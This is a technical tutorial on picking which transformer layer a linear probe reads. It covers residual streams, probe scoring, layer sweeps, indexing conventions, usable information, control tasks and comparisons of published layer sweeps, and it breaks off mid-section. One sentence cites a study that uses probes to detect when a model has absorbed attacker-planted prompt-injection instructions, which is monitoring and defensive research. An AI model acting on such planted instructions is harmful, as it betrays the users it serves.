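# Choosing which transformer layer to read with a probe

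## Probes, layers and the layer sweep

A probe is a small classifier that uses a neural network's internal activations to predict a property of the text the network is processing, or of what the network is about to do. To build one, a researcher runs labelled examples through the network, records the activations and fits the classifier to the labels, without changing the network. Safety researchers often use probes to predict whether a statement is true or a request is harmful. A probe needs only a few hundred labelled examples and one matrix multiplication per input, according to Tsatsos (2026) in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*.

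A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, is a stack of similar blocks, and each block produces its own activations. Someone building a probe that reads one layer has to choose which block's activations to use. Llama-3.1-8B, a mid-sized open model from Meta, has 32 blocks, so there are 32 layers to choose from.

### The residual stream

Text enters a transformer as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A lookup table, the embedding, turns each token into a vector of d numbers (d is 4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B). Every block then adds two things to that vector. Its attention part brings in information from other tokens, and its feedforward network works on each token's vector separately. In the notation of *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024), with the indices shifted by one, the update at a given token is

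h(l+1) = h(l) + a(l+1) + f(l+1)

where h(0) is the embedding, h(l) is the vector after block l, and a and f are the outputs of the attention part and the feedforward network. The formula leaves out the normalisation steps, which rescale the vector before each part uses it.

The running vector h is the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) popularised this view of the model in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* and pointed out that the stream at any depth is the original embedding plus the outputs of all the blocks so far. What one block adds stays in the stream unless a later block cancels it. So neighbouring layers share most of their content, and a probe at layer 20 has access to much of what a probe at layer 12 would find, though the additions from eight more blocks may make it harder to detect.

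Here, a layer is one whole block, so reading layer 12 means taking h(12), the residual stream just after the twelfth block. After the last block, the model multiplies the final residual vector by the unembedding matrix, which gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. A softmax turns those scores into probabilities for the next token. The unembedding is therefore a linear classifier on the final residual vector, with the next token as the label.

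### A linear probe and its score

A linear probe does the same kind of thing with a label of the researcher's choosing. For a yes-or-no property it computes

z = w · h + b, p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

where h is the activation vector, w is a list of d weights, b is an offset and p is the predicted probability of "yes". Training looks for the w and b that minimise the cross-entropy, the average over the training examples of −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)], where y is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". This is ordinary logistic regression. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) uses exactly this set-up to detect whether a model has just taken in instructions that an attacker planted in its input.

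The method goes back to Alain and Bengio (2016). In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, they compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network. They blocked the probe's gradients from flowing back into the network, so that training the probe could not change the network. They also noted that fitting a linear classifier is a convex problem, so differences between layers don't come from one fit getting stuck in a worse local minimum than another.

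Probes can overfit. A probe on Llama-3.1-8B has 4,097 adjustable numbers, and Tsatsos had 450 prompts in the main dataset. With more weights than examples, a linear classifier can usually fit the training labels perfectly, even if they are randomly shuffled. One precaution is regularisation, a penalty that shrinks the weights towards zero. In the scikit-learn library, a smaller value of the setting C means stronger shrinkage. The other precaution is to score the probe on examples outside its training set. Decodability is how well a given type of probe predicts the property from one layer on such examples.

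Accuracy, the share of correct answers, is the simplest score, but it depends on where the researcher sets the cut-off between "yes" and "no" and on how common each answer is. One of Tsatsos's evaluation sets has 1,819 safe prompts and 655 unsafe ones, so a classifier that always answered "safe" would be right 74% of the time. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) depends on neither. It is the probability that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. If two harmful prompts score 0.9 and 0.4 and two harmless ones score 0.6 and 0.1, three of the four harmful–harmless pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.75. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect ranking is 1. The classifier that always answers "safe" gets 0.5, because it gives every prompt the same score and ties count as half.

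A careful study divides its labelled data three ways:

- Training data fit the probe's weights.
- Validation data settle everything else, such as the strength of the regularisation and the layer.
- Test data score the finished probe, once.

*Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025) probed 25 models for word identity and grammatical form, using 70% of the data for training, 10% for validation and 20% for testing. When labels are scarce, researchers often use cross-validation instead, so that each example is used for training in some rounds and for scoring in others.

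A random split can put related prompts in both the training and test sets, so a probe could score well by recognising a family of prompts from training. Tsatsos's main dataset, XSTest, pairs safe and unsafe prompts that use the same alarming words, such as a question about killing a Python process and one about killing a person. Tsatsos therefore merged the prompts into eight groups and always held out a whole group for testing.

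### The sweep

A layer sweep trains and scores the same kind of probe at every layer, or at an evenly spaced subset. It goes like this:

1. Fix the token position or the pooling. Every token has its own residual stream, and a probe needs one vector per example. The usual options are the last token or an average over several.
2. Run the model once on every example and store that vector at every layer.
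3. Fit one probe per layer on the training data. Each layer gets the same preprocessing and the same search over regularisation strengths.
4. Score every probe on the validation data. The plot of score against layer is the layer curve.
5. Choose a layer from the curve.
6. Score the probe from that layer once on the test data, and report that number. A test set that has already helped to pick the layer gives too flattering a score.

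The token position chosen in step 1 varies a lot between studies. Tsatsos averages the last eight tokens of the prompt. Li and Subramani use the last piece of the word they are asking about. *Auditing Framing-Sensitive Behavioral Instability in Large Language Models for Mental Health Interactions* (2026) uses the last token of the model's reply. Late positions are popular because each token in a typical language model attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so its vector can't contain information about the text after it. The choice of position has to stay the same across the sweep, or the layer curve will mix the effect of depth with the effect of position.

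The equal treatment in step 3 also matters because activations can differ in scale from layer to layer. A layer with small values needs large weights, which the regularisation penalises, so without a correction, part of the layer curve would reflect scale rather than content. The usual remedy is to standardise each of the d coordinates by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, both computed on the training data alone.

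Choosing the best layer in step 5 is often difficult because the layer with the highest score depends on the data used for scoring. With 200 validation examples and an accuracy around 90%, the standard error of a single score is about two percentage points, so a one-point lead over the next layer is weak evidence. Scoring both layers on the same examples helps somewhat, because much of the noise is common to both. Layer curves often have a plateau, a run of neighbouring layers whose scores differ by no more than this noise, and which of those layers scores highest is partly due to chance.

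The procedure requires one forward pass per example, then one small fit for each combination of layer and regularisation strength. For a 32-layer model and five strengths, that makes 160 logistic regressions on a few thousand columns each, which take little compute compared with running the model. Storage needs more planning, because one 4,096-number vector at each of 32 layers, at two bytes per number, takes 262 kilobytes per example, or 2.6 gigabytes for 10,000 examples. Keeping every token of a 500-token prompt would multiply that by 500, which is the practical reason to choose the pooling method first.

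Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026) worked this way in the vision half of *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, a study with more than 144,000 probe evaluations. They attached recording functions, called hooks, to the model and averaged each layer's vectors during a single pass. They wrote the averages straight to disk and fitted the probes afterwards.

### What "layer 16" can mean

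Two people who both say they read layer 16 of a 32-layer model may have read different vectors.

Much of the confusion over layer numbers comes from two ways of counting. Hugging Face's *Model outputs*, a documentation page for the Transformers library, describes a list called `hidden_states` with one entry for the embedding and one for the output of each layer, so a 32-layer model returns 33 entries. Entry 0 is the embedding and entry 16 is the stream after the sixteenth block. The code's own list of blocks also starts at zero but leaves out the embedding, so block 16 is the seventeenth block. Hooking that block's input gives entry 16, and hooking its output gives entry 17.

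The output of one block is the same vector as the input of the next. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) labels the stream before a block "pre" and writes the output of block l as the "pre" of block l+1. It labels the stream between attention and the feedforward network "mid", and "layer 16" could also mean this vector. Odonnat and colleagues record activations at eight places inside every block.

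| Place in a 32-layer model | Entry in `hidden_states` | Block index in the code (output) | Share of layers, l/L | Share counted from zero, (l−1)/(L−1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 0 | none | 0 | none |
| After the 1st block | 1 | 0 | 0.03 | 0 |
| After the 16th block | 16 | 15 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| After the 17th block | 17 | 16 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| After the 32nd block | 32, perhaps normalised | 31 | 1 | 1 |

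An error of one layer rarely matters much to a layer curve in the middle of the model, but it can at the bottom. A token's embedding contains nothing about the tokens around it. If every prompt ends in the same token, as happens when a chat format adds a fixed marker, then in a model like Llama the last-token embedding is the same for every example. If "layer 0" means the embedding, a probe on it must then score exactly 0.5. After the first block, attention has brought in information from the rest of the prompt.

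Models such as GPT-2 apply a final normalisation between the last block and the unembedding, as *VISIT* (2023) describes, so "the final layer" can mean the residual stream before or after that step. Hugging Face warns that some models normalise the last hidden state before returning it, so the last entry in the list of hidden states may be the only one that has been through this step. This can change a probe's score, because the normalisation divides each example's vector by that vector's own size, and standardising the coordinates afterwards does not undo that. A hook on the last block gives the unnormalised vector.

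Comparing layers across models of different depths calls for relative depth, a layer's position as a share of the total. There are two conventions for calculating it. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026), a study of hallucination detection, divides the layer number by the number of layers, so layer 19 of 28 is at 0.68. Odonnat and colleagues count layers from zero and convert a depth of p per cent to layer int(p/100 × (L − 1)), where L is the number of layers and int drops the fraction. In a 32-layer model, 60% gives int(18.6) = 18, which is the nineteenth block; the first convention puts that block at 0.59. The difference is small, and a reader can correct for it if the study gives its formula. *PEP* also reports the number of layers left to the end, which can differ between layers at the same relative depth. Layer 24 of 32 and layer 48 of 64 are both at 0.75, but they are 8 and 16 layers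 from the end.

### The choice, and the old default

Anyone building a single-layer probe has to pick one layer for one property in one model, using a limited supply of labels. For a long time, many people read the last layer by default, and Odonnat and colleagues still describe that as standard practice in 2026.

Evidence supported the habit of probing the last layer. Alain and Bengio probed ResNet-50, an image classifier, for the same thousand categories it had been trained to distinguish. The probes' error on validation data fell almost without interruption, from 94% after the first residual block to 31% after the last. They explained that training directly pushes the last layer to make the categories linearly separable, because the network's output is a linear classifier on that layer, and that any separability in earlier layers is a by-product. Convenience probably contributed too, because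 the Transformers library returns the intermediate layers only to users who ask for them.

But in that experiment the probe and the network had the same task. Training pushes a language model's last layer towards predicting the next token, which is a different task from, for example, detecting harmful requests. Odonnat and colleagues object to applying the old result to language models for this reason, and the middle layers of these models do often give better probe scores than the last.

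## What a probe's score at one layer measures

A linear probe can score higher at a middle layer than at a later one, even though a transformer computes each later layer from the earlier ones. In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026), the accuracy of a linear probe for falsehood in the language model Minerva-7B peaked at 0.77 at 32% of the model's depth and fell to about 0.61 in later layers. Either the later layers have lost information about the label, or they still contain it in a form that a linear probe can't read.

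### The data-processing inequality

Information theory has a precise rule about this. The mutual information between a vector X and a label Y is

I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

where H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label in bits, and H(Y | X) is the uncertainty that remains for an ideal observer who knows X and can do any amount of computation. A balanced yes-or-no label has an uncertainty of 1 bit. The data-processing inequality states that, for any function t,

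I(t(X); Y) ≤ I(X; Y).

Computing on X can destroy information about Y but can't create any.

It is tempting to conclude that a probe at layer 13 can't have more to work with than a probe at layer 12. For a probe that reads one token position, that's wrong, because a block takes the vectors at all positions as its input. Write S(l) for the whole set of vectors after block l. Then S(l+1) is a function of S(l), so

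I(S(l+1); Y) ≤ I(S(l); Y).

The vector at a single position after block l+1 is also a function of S(l), so it can't contain more information about the label than S(l) does. But it can contain more than the vector at the same position one layer earlier, because attention brings in content from other tokens. The fixed marker at the end of a chat prompt is the extreme case, since everything a probe finds there came in through attention. In a related result, *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the estimated entropy of the vectors at a given position is higher in deeper layers. But entropy measures the vectors' total variation, not how much information they contain about a particular label.

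The inequality allows the information at one position to rise or fall with depth, but the information in all positions together can only stay level or fall, and it may hardly fall at all. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) assumed that BERT, a widely studied transformer from 2018, never produces the same vector for two different sentences or positions. An ideal observer could then recover the sentence from BERT's output, so the output must contain exactly as much information about any label as the sentence does. The researchers consider the assumption mild, though it ignores the limited precision of computer arithmetic. If it also holds at the intermediate layers, a plot of mutual information against depth would be flat, and curves of probe scores by layer must measure something else.

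### Information that a probe can use

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, replaced the ideal observer with a limited one. Choose a set V of classifiers that the observer may use, for instance all logistic regressions. The remaining uncertainty is then the lowest average loss that any classifier in the set can reach:

H_V(Y | X) = min over f in V of the average of −log f[x](y)

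where f[x](y) is the probability that classifier f gives to the correct label y after seeing x. The usable information, or V-information, is the improvement over the best classifier that doesn't see x:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X).

If V contains every possible function, V-information equals mutual information. If V contains only logistic regressions, H_V(Y | X) is the lowest cross-entropy a linear probe could reach with unlimited training data. Decodability estimates the same kind of quantity from limited data, usually as accuracy or AUROC instead of bits.

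Processing data can increase its usable information, so usable information does not satisfy the data-processing inequality. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message, which is as informative as the plain text to a reader with unlimited computing power. For any realistic reader, decrypting the message creates usable information.

A transformer block can raise or lower a linear probe's score without changing how much information the residual stream holds about the label. Suppose two coordinates of the residual stream, a and b, are each +1 or −1 at random, and the label is "yes" when they are equal. Together they determine the label, so their mutual information with it is 1 bit. But a logistic regression on a and b can do no better than predict 0.5 every time, so the linearly usable information is zero. If the next feedforward network writes the product ab into a third coordinate,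 a linear probe can read the label perfectly, and the usable information rises to 1 bit. If a later block cancels that coordinate, the usable information falls back to zero, although a and b still determine the label.

Pimentel and colleagues disagreed that probes should be limited in this way. They argued that a probe's job is to estimate mutual information, so researchers should use the most accurate probe they can find, however complex. They added that a perfect probe would only teach us about language, because the network's vectors contain the same information as the sentence. Their own experiment shows that real probes are far from perfect. They trained deep probes for part of speech in eleven languages, on BERT's vectors and on fastText vectors, which are the same for a word in every context. BERT's vectors contain at least as much information as fastText's, yet the estimate for BERT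 was lower in six languages, by 0.13 bits in Turkish. Pimentel and colleagues attributed this to the limited training data and called for a proper definition of "ease of extraction".

Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) replied in *Conditional probing* that mutual information is the wrong target because it doesn't increase when a network makes a property easier to predict. Their view is more useful for choosing a layer, since someone with a few hundred labels and a linear probe needs to know what that probe can learn from those labels rather than what an ideal observer could deduce.

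### Controls for a layer curve

A probe can score high on part-of-speech tagging just by identifying each word. Most English words are nearly always the same part of speech, so the probe can predict the tag without using anything else the network computes.

The easiest check is to train the same probe on the embedding, before any block has run. *How Much is Left?* (2026) trained probes on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to predict how many tokens of its answer remained. The error was high in the early layers, fell through the middle of the network and levelled off at around 80 tokens in the upper third. The probe on the embedding did far worse, so the current token alone can't explain the result.

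Another control uses a network with the same architecture but random weights. This network still passes on each word's identity and mixes in neighbouring tokens, which a probe can use, but none of the probe's score comes from what the trained network learned about context.

Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced a third control in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. It changes the labels by giving every word in the vocabulary a random part-of-speech tag and using that tag wherever the word occurs. A probe can only do well on this task by recognising words and memorising their tags. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on this control task. Low selectivity means the probe could have reached much of its score by memorising.

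They applied this to ELMo, an older language model with two recurrent layers instead of transformer blocks. Earlier studies had found that the first layer was better than the second for predicting part of speech. The table shows their results in per cent, with selectivity in percentage points. The control accuracies for the second layer and the untrained network come from subtracting selectivity from part-of-speech accuracy.

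| Vectors from | Linear probe: real task | Linear probe: control task | Linear probe: selectivity | Probe with one hidden layer: real task | Probe with one hidden layer: selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 | 97.1 | 1.6 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 | 97.3 | 4.5 |
| ELMo, layer 2 | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 | 97.0 | 8.8 |

Probes on layer 1 are 0.6 points more accurate than probes on layer 2, which are barely more accurate than probes on an untrained network, but probes on layer 2 are 5.4 points more selective. Hewitt and Liang suggested that word identity is easier to read from layer 1, which is closer to the embedding, and that the resulting advantage in accuracy has little to do with a better representation of grammar. They describe layer 2 as more selective for all probes, but their results show the opposite for a bilinear probe, the closest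 equivalent of a linear probe for pairs of words, when it had to find the word that each word depends on grammatically. Its selectivity was 6.7 on layer 1 and 6.2 on layer 2.

Pimentel and colleagues objected that selectivity rewards probes for being bad at memorising, when memorising words is a normal part of knowing a language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that adds a trained prompt to the model's input. The probe scored 74.48% on the control task, which would make it the least selective in the comparison, although another test in the same paper suggested the opposite. *Probing via Prompting* also questions the assumption that a score on random labels can only reflect what the probe itself learned. For whole prompts, the control task's random labels have to be assigned to something that recurs, such as the topic or the template. If every prompt is different and has its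 own random label, the score on new prompts will be near chance at every layer.

Hewitt and colleagues later found a more direct way to account for word identity. They train one probe on the embedding alone and another on the embedding joined to the layer's vector, and report the difference. This measures only what the layer adds, so the score doesn't fall when the layer drops information the embedding already held. For ELMo, subtracting the embedding's score from the layer's gave 0.20 bits of part-of-speech information at layer 1 and 0.16 at layer 2. The new method gave 0.22 and 0.20, which halved layer 1's lead.

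The new method also changed the part-of-speech results for RoBERTa, a 12-layer relative of BERT. With simple subtraction, part-of-speech information declined in the later layers. With the new method, only the information already in the embedding faded, while the information that depends on context persisted into much deeper layers. The curves for named entities and sentiment did not change.

These controls mostly affect how to interpret a curve. If the only goal is to predict a label on similar text, word identity is a legitimate clue, and the ordinary validation score is the right one for comparing layers.

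### What each layer adds

A layer curve shows how much a probe can read at each depth, including everything carried over from below. Kunz and Kuhlmann (2022), in *Where Does Linguistic Information Emerge in Neural Language Models?*, wanted to know where the information first appears. They compared each layer with the one before it:

gain(l) = Acc([h(l); h(l−1)]) − Acc(h(l−1))

where Acc is probe accuracy and the square brackets mean that the probe receives both vectors joined together. Including the previous layer's vector prevents a block from losing credit for new information because it dropped something old.

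One study used small neural-network probes on seven 12-layer BERT models, each for a different language. One task was to find a word's syntactic parent, the word it depends on grammatically, and another was to find the parent's parent. Averaged over the seven models, accuracy peaked at layer 6.1 for parents and 6.7 for grandparents, but the largest gain over the previous layer came at layers 2.1 and 2.0, respectively. The first three layers accounted for 67% of the sum of all positive gains for parents and 61% for grandparents.

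The probe's score for syntax is highest in the middle of BERT but rises fastest near the bottom, so the two measures place syntax in different layers. The middle layers score best because many small gains have accumulated there. Kunz and Kuhlmann took the early gains as a sign that their probes relied on fairly shallow clues, since the first few chances to look at neighbouring words helped most.

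Individual models varied widely around these averages. The first three layers' share for parents ranged from 27% in the Hebrew model to 79% in the Czech and English ones. The models differed in training data as well as language, so we can't tell from this study why the share varied. The measure also leaves out drops in the score. For choosing a layer, the score at that layer matters more than the change from the previous one, because the probe can use information from any earlier block as long as it is still readable.

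### Readable, computed and used

A high score at layer l shows that the probe can read the property there, but not that block l computed it. An earlier block may have computed it, and the residual stream carried it forward. Even a sudden gain at layer l could mean that the block copied the information from another token or made an existing encoding easier to read.

A high score at layer l does not show that the model uses the property after that layer. To test that, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the output changes. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) did this with BERT in *Amnesic Probing*. They trained a linear classifier for a property, removed the directions it relied on from the vectors, and trained another classifier on what was left. They repeated this until a classifier did hardly better than always guessing the most common label. Then they measured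 how well BERT could still predict words. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

The table gives results for the last layer in per cent, with the words visible in the input. Before any removal, BERT predicted about 94% of the words correctly.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Word prediction after removing the property | Word prediction after removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
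| Part of speech (12 classes) | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entities | 93.5 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Elazar and colleagues found no correlation between how accurately a probe could predict a property and how much removing that property harmed word prediction, though with only six properties the test had little power to detect one. A probe could find phrase boundaries with 83–85% accuracy, against 59% for always guessing the most common label, but removing the phrase-boundary information did not harm word prediction, while removing part-of-speech information harmed it a great deal.

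They also removed properties at earlier layers and let the rest of the network run. When the words were visible, probes could read part of speech with more than 80% accuracy at every layer, but removing it did the most damage at layer 11, where BERT's accuracy fell by 41 points. When they masked the words, so that BERT had to guess them from context, removal mattered most around layer 3 and at layer 12, even though probes could read part of speech accurately only towards the last layers. The most readable layer can therefore be well before or well after the layer where removal does the most harm.

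The method removes only what a linear classifier can find, and it may also remove other features that correlate with the property. Later blocks can also rebuild the removed information. Removing part of speech at any of the first seven layers lowered the scores of probes on later layers by only about 6 to 13 points. A small effect from early removal is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't use the property.

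The same gap appears with truthfulness, a property closer to safety work. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) studied a truthfulness probe using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into many separate features. Intervening on the features most closely aligned with the probe's weights changed the model's behaviour in 6.1% of cases, compared with 17.6% for features chosen partly using data on how they activate. A monitor that only has to predict a label can use any readable layer, but anyone who wants to steer the model at that layer has to test the intervention itself.

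## Where along the depth properties are easiest to read

Early sweeps across transformer layers mostly looked at grammar. Li and Subramani describe the resulting view as a hierarchy, with surface features of words in the lower layers, then syntax, then meaning. *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (Tenney, Das and Pavlick, 2019) is a well-known version of this view. Odonnat and colleagues summarise it as showing that the steps of a traditional language-processing system appear at identifiable depths in BERT. In the same year, Liu and colleagues probed intermediate layers to find out what linguistic knowledge such models contain. Kunz and Kuhlmann's syntax probes peaked around layer 6 of 12, which is consistent with this hierarchy.

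Much of that work studied single words or pairs of words in BERT, which fills in missing words. A safety monitor usually needs one label for a whole prompt or answer, read from a model that predicts the next token. More recent sweeps are closer to that case, but their results differ on how much better it is to read an earlier layer than the last one.

### A large gain on 32 tasks

In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) tested whether the last layer gives the best text embedding. A text embedding is a single vector for a whole text, unlike the token embeddings that enter a transformer's first block. The researchers scored every layer's output on 32 English tasks from the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark (MTEB), a public set of tests.

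There are five types of task. Only the classification tasks involve training a classifier on the vectors, and the rest involve comparing or grouping the vectors as they are.

| Type of task | Number of tasks | What a good score requires |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | 10 | A classifier can predict a label, such as emotion, intent or toxicity |
| Sentence similarity | 9 | Sentences that people judged similar have similar vectors |
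| Clustering | 6 | Automatic grouping of the vectors recovers the true categories |
| Reranking | 4 | Relevant texts have vectors closer to the query than irrelevant ones |
| Pair classification | 3 | Similarity separates duplicate pairs from other pairs |

The models had several architectures. Pythia and Llama 3 predict the next token, like most current language models. LLM2Vec is a modified Llama 3 in which each token can also attend to later ones. The models also included BERT and Mamba. Mamba is not a transformer and processes text through a recurrent state.

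Skean and colleagues found that in nearly every task, some intermediate layer did better than the last one. The best layer was often around the middle of the model. The average improvement ranged from 2% to 16%, which they call absolute, so 16% should mean 16 points on a 100-point scale. The pattern held in all the architectures they tested.

Skean and colleagues also probed five image models for the categories in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. In four of them, unlike in the language models, accuracy rose all the way to the last layers. In the fifth, AIM, it peaked in the middle. AIM learns to predict the next patch of an image, much as a language model predicts the next token, and they concluded that this kind of training causes the mid-depth peak.

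The training objective can't fully explain this, because BERT isn't trained to predict the next token and its intermediate layers also beat its last one. The label matters in image models too. Odonnat and colleagues tested 15 image models on 18 datasets and found little to gain from earlier layers on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles. On Quickdraw, a set of simple drawings, they compared one version from each of their four model families. Intermediate layers clearly beat the last layer in all four, including families not trained to predict the next patch.

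### A small gain on 24 tasks

For language models, Odonnat and colleagues found much less to gain on the residual stream. They tested three models each from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, ranging from 1 to 12 billion parameters, on 24 classification tasks from the multilingual version of MTEB. The tasks cover 31 languages and include classifying sentiment in Bulgarian shop reviews, sarcasm in Korean and the topics of Swahili news.

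Each text's vector was the average of its token vectors, excluding padding and the special start and end tokens. The benchmark's procedure then draws 8 to 16 training examples per label, fits a logistic regression and scores it on the test data. It repeats this ten times to reduce the effect of which examples happen to be drawn.

The language half of the study covers nine models with 284 blocks in total. Scoring eight places in each block on 24 tasks gives 54,528 results, but only 6,816 of these come from the residual stream after a block.

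The table compares the last layer with the layer at 60% depth, which is the 22nd of 36 blocks in Qwen3 8B. Scores are average percentage accuracies over the 24 tasks, and changes are in percentage points. Because of rounding, some changes differ by 0.1 from the difference between the scores shown.

| Model | Last layer | 60% depth | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 55.5 | 56.1 | +0.6 |
| Qwen3 4B | 56.6 | 56.7 | +0.1 |
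| Qwen3 8B | 57.6 | 58.3 | +0.7 |
| Llama 3 1B | 56.6 | 55.5 | −1.1 |
| Llama 3 3B | 58.9 | 59.7 | +0.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 59.9 | 61.3 | +1.3 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 59.1 | 59.3 | +0.2 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 60.9 | 61.7 | +0.8 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 61.5 | 62.6 | +1.0 |

Eight of the nine models did better at 60% depth, but the average gain was only half a point. Llama 3 1B lost 1.1 points, 0.8 of them on Siswati news, where its accuracy fell from 70.8% to 51.6%. That task has only 80 documents, so the standard error of one score is around five points.

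Each block normalises the residual stream just before its feedforward network. Probing this normalised vector instead of the residual stream itself helped more than changing the layer. At 60% depth, probes on the normalised vector scored 2.0 to 3.5 points higher than probes on the last layer's residual stream, depending on the model.

Normalisation can't add information about a token, since it only rescales the token's vector. The vector is also taken before the block's feedforward network has added anything, so the gain probably comes from the vector's form. Without normalisation, tokens with very large vectors can dominate the average over a text. Differences in scale may also have affected the fit, because Odonnat and colleagues describe standardising the coordinates in their image experiments but not in their language experiments. Repeating the language sweep with standardised coordinates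 would test this.

### A dip in the middle

Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026) ran a third sweep in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* and found weak results in the region where Skean and colleagues found the best ones. They used MTEB to score every layer of Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, both before and after instruction tuning, and of two models trained to produce text embeddings.

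On classification, retrieval and sentence similarity, scores rose through the early layers, dipped at around 40–60% depth and then recovered. The highest scores usually came in the last few layers, though not consistently in the last one. Some embedding models didn't dip, and instead stayed level or improved slowly in the middle layers before rising sharply.

The effect of depth also depended on the type of task. Reranking scores hardly changed with depth. Clustering scores generally improved but fluctuated from layer to layer, partly because a small change in a text's vector can lead the clustering algorithm to assign it to a different group.

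Rizwan and colleagues also tested whether vectors reflect meaning or just wording. Each item in this test has three texts: an anchor a, a paraphrase p, and a distractor d that shares many words with the anchor but means something else. For example, the anchor might be "The red car is behind the truck", the paraphrase "Behind the truck is a red car" and the distractor "The red truck is behind the car". A layer passes if

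D(a, p) < min(D(a, d), D(p, d))

where D is the distance between two vectors after scaling both to length 1. The anchor and its paraphrase must be closer to each other than either is to the distractor. If the three distances were in random order, a layer would pass a third of the time.

The shape of the curve depended on how they turned a text into one vector. When they averaged over the tokens, the pass rate often fell in the middle layers and then recovered, whereas with the last token it tended to stay flat or improve gradually over those layers. Averaging generally worked better, most clearly on the CounterFact dataset, whose distractors mainly swap one named entity for another. With either method, the models separated paraphrases from distractors more reliably in the later layers.

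This test measures distance, so it gives little evidence about what a trained probe could do. A logistic regression could still read some other property perfectly from a layer that fails every item. The MTEB classification results are closer to probing, and they do conflict with the mid-depth peak that Skean and colleagues found.

Rizwan and colleagues' results conflict less with Odonnat and colleagues' results for the residual stream than with those for normalised vectors. A curve could dip in the middle, peak shortly before the end and drop at the last layer, and still have almost equal scores at 60% and 100% depth. But Odonnat and colleagues found that normalised vectors worked best near 50% depth in Llama 3 and Gemma 3, the two families in which Rizwan and colleagues report a dip.

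### Why the gains differ

Part of the gap between Skean and colleagues' 2–16 points and Odonnat and colleagues' half a point arises because Skean and colleagues report the best layer, while Odonnat and colleagues report a fixed depth of 60%. Odonnat and colleagues picked that depth because the normalised vectors tended to do best around there, but the residual stream may do best elsewhere.

A fairer comparison uses the best residual-stream layer for each model. In Odonnat and colleagues' study, the best combination of layer and place in the block beat the last layer's residual stream by 2.9 points on average. The best residual-stream layer achieved 39% of that gain, or about 1.1 points. This is below the bottom of Skean and colleagues' range, even though both studies picked the best layer by its test score, which favours that layer.

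The tasks are another likely cause, because 22 of Skean and colleagues' 32 tasks involve no trained classifier. Suppose two texts have the vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1), and the second coordinate encodes the property of interest. Their cosine similarity is

(10 × 10 − 1 × 1) / (10² + 1²) = 99/101 = 0.98

so any task based on similarity would treat them as near-duplicates. A logistic regression could separate them perfectly by putting all its weight on the second coordinate. If the last layer has a few large coordinates that are much the same for every text, its similarity scores will suffer far more than its probe scores.

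That mechanism is plausible, but it may not be the full explanation. Clustering also involves no trained classifier, yet it generally improved with depth in Rizwan and colleagues' sweep.

The 24 multilingual tasks are also hard for these models, and when no layer does well on a task, scores can't differ much between layers. On DaLAJ, which involves judging whether a Swedish sentence is acceptable, average accuracy across the nine models was 50.2% at the last layer and 50.5% at 60% depth, about the same as guessing. Tasks like this pull the average gain towards zero.

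The models differ too. Skean and colleagues included BERT and Pythia, and used the 410-million-parameter Pythia for much of their analysis. Odonnat and colleagues used newer models, all with at least a billion parameters. Pooling may also matter, since it changed the curves so much in the paraphrase test. Odonnat and colleagues averaged over tokens throughout, while Skean and colleagues don't say how they pooled tokens for the task scores.

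None of the three studies changed one of these factors while holding the others fixed, so we can't say how much each contributed. For someone planning a linear probe on a recent model, Odonnat and colleagues' set-up is the closest match, because they train a logistic regression for every task. Their results suggest that picking the best residual-stream layer gains around one point on average, though the gain varies by much more than that between properties.

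### Word identity fades and inflection stays

Li and Subramani's sweep shows how much the property matters, because it compares two properties of the same words in the same models. One is the word's lemma, or dictionary form, which is "walk" for both "walk" and "walked". The other is its inflection, such as past tense or plural. They tested 19 models on English, from BERT and GPT-2 to Llama 3.1, and six on Chinese, German, French, Russian and Turkish.

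Their linear probe was ridge regression, which has an exact solution:

W = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹ XᵀY

Each row of X is the activation vector for one word. Y has a column for each class, with a 1 for the word's correct class and 0 elsewhere. The regularisation strength λ is 0.01. To classify a new word, the probe multiplies the word's activation vector by W and picks the class with the largest result.

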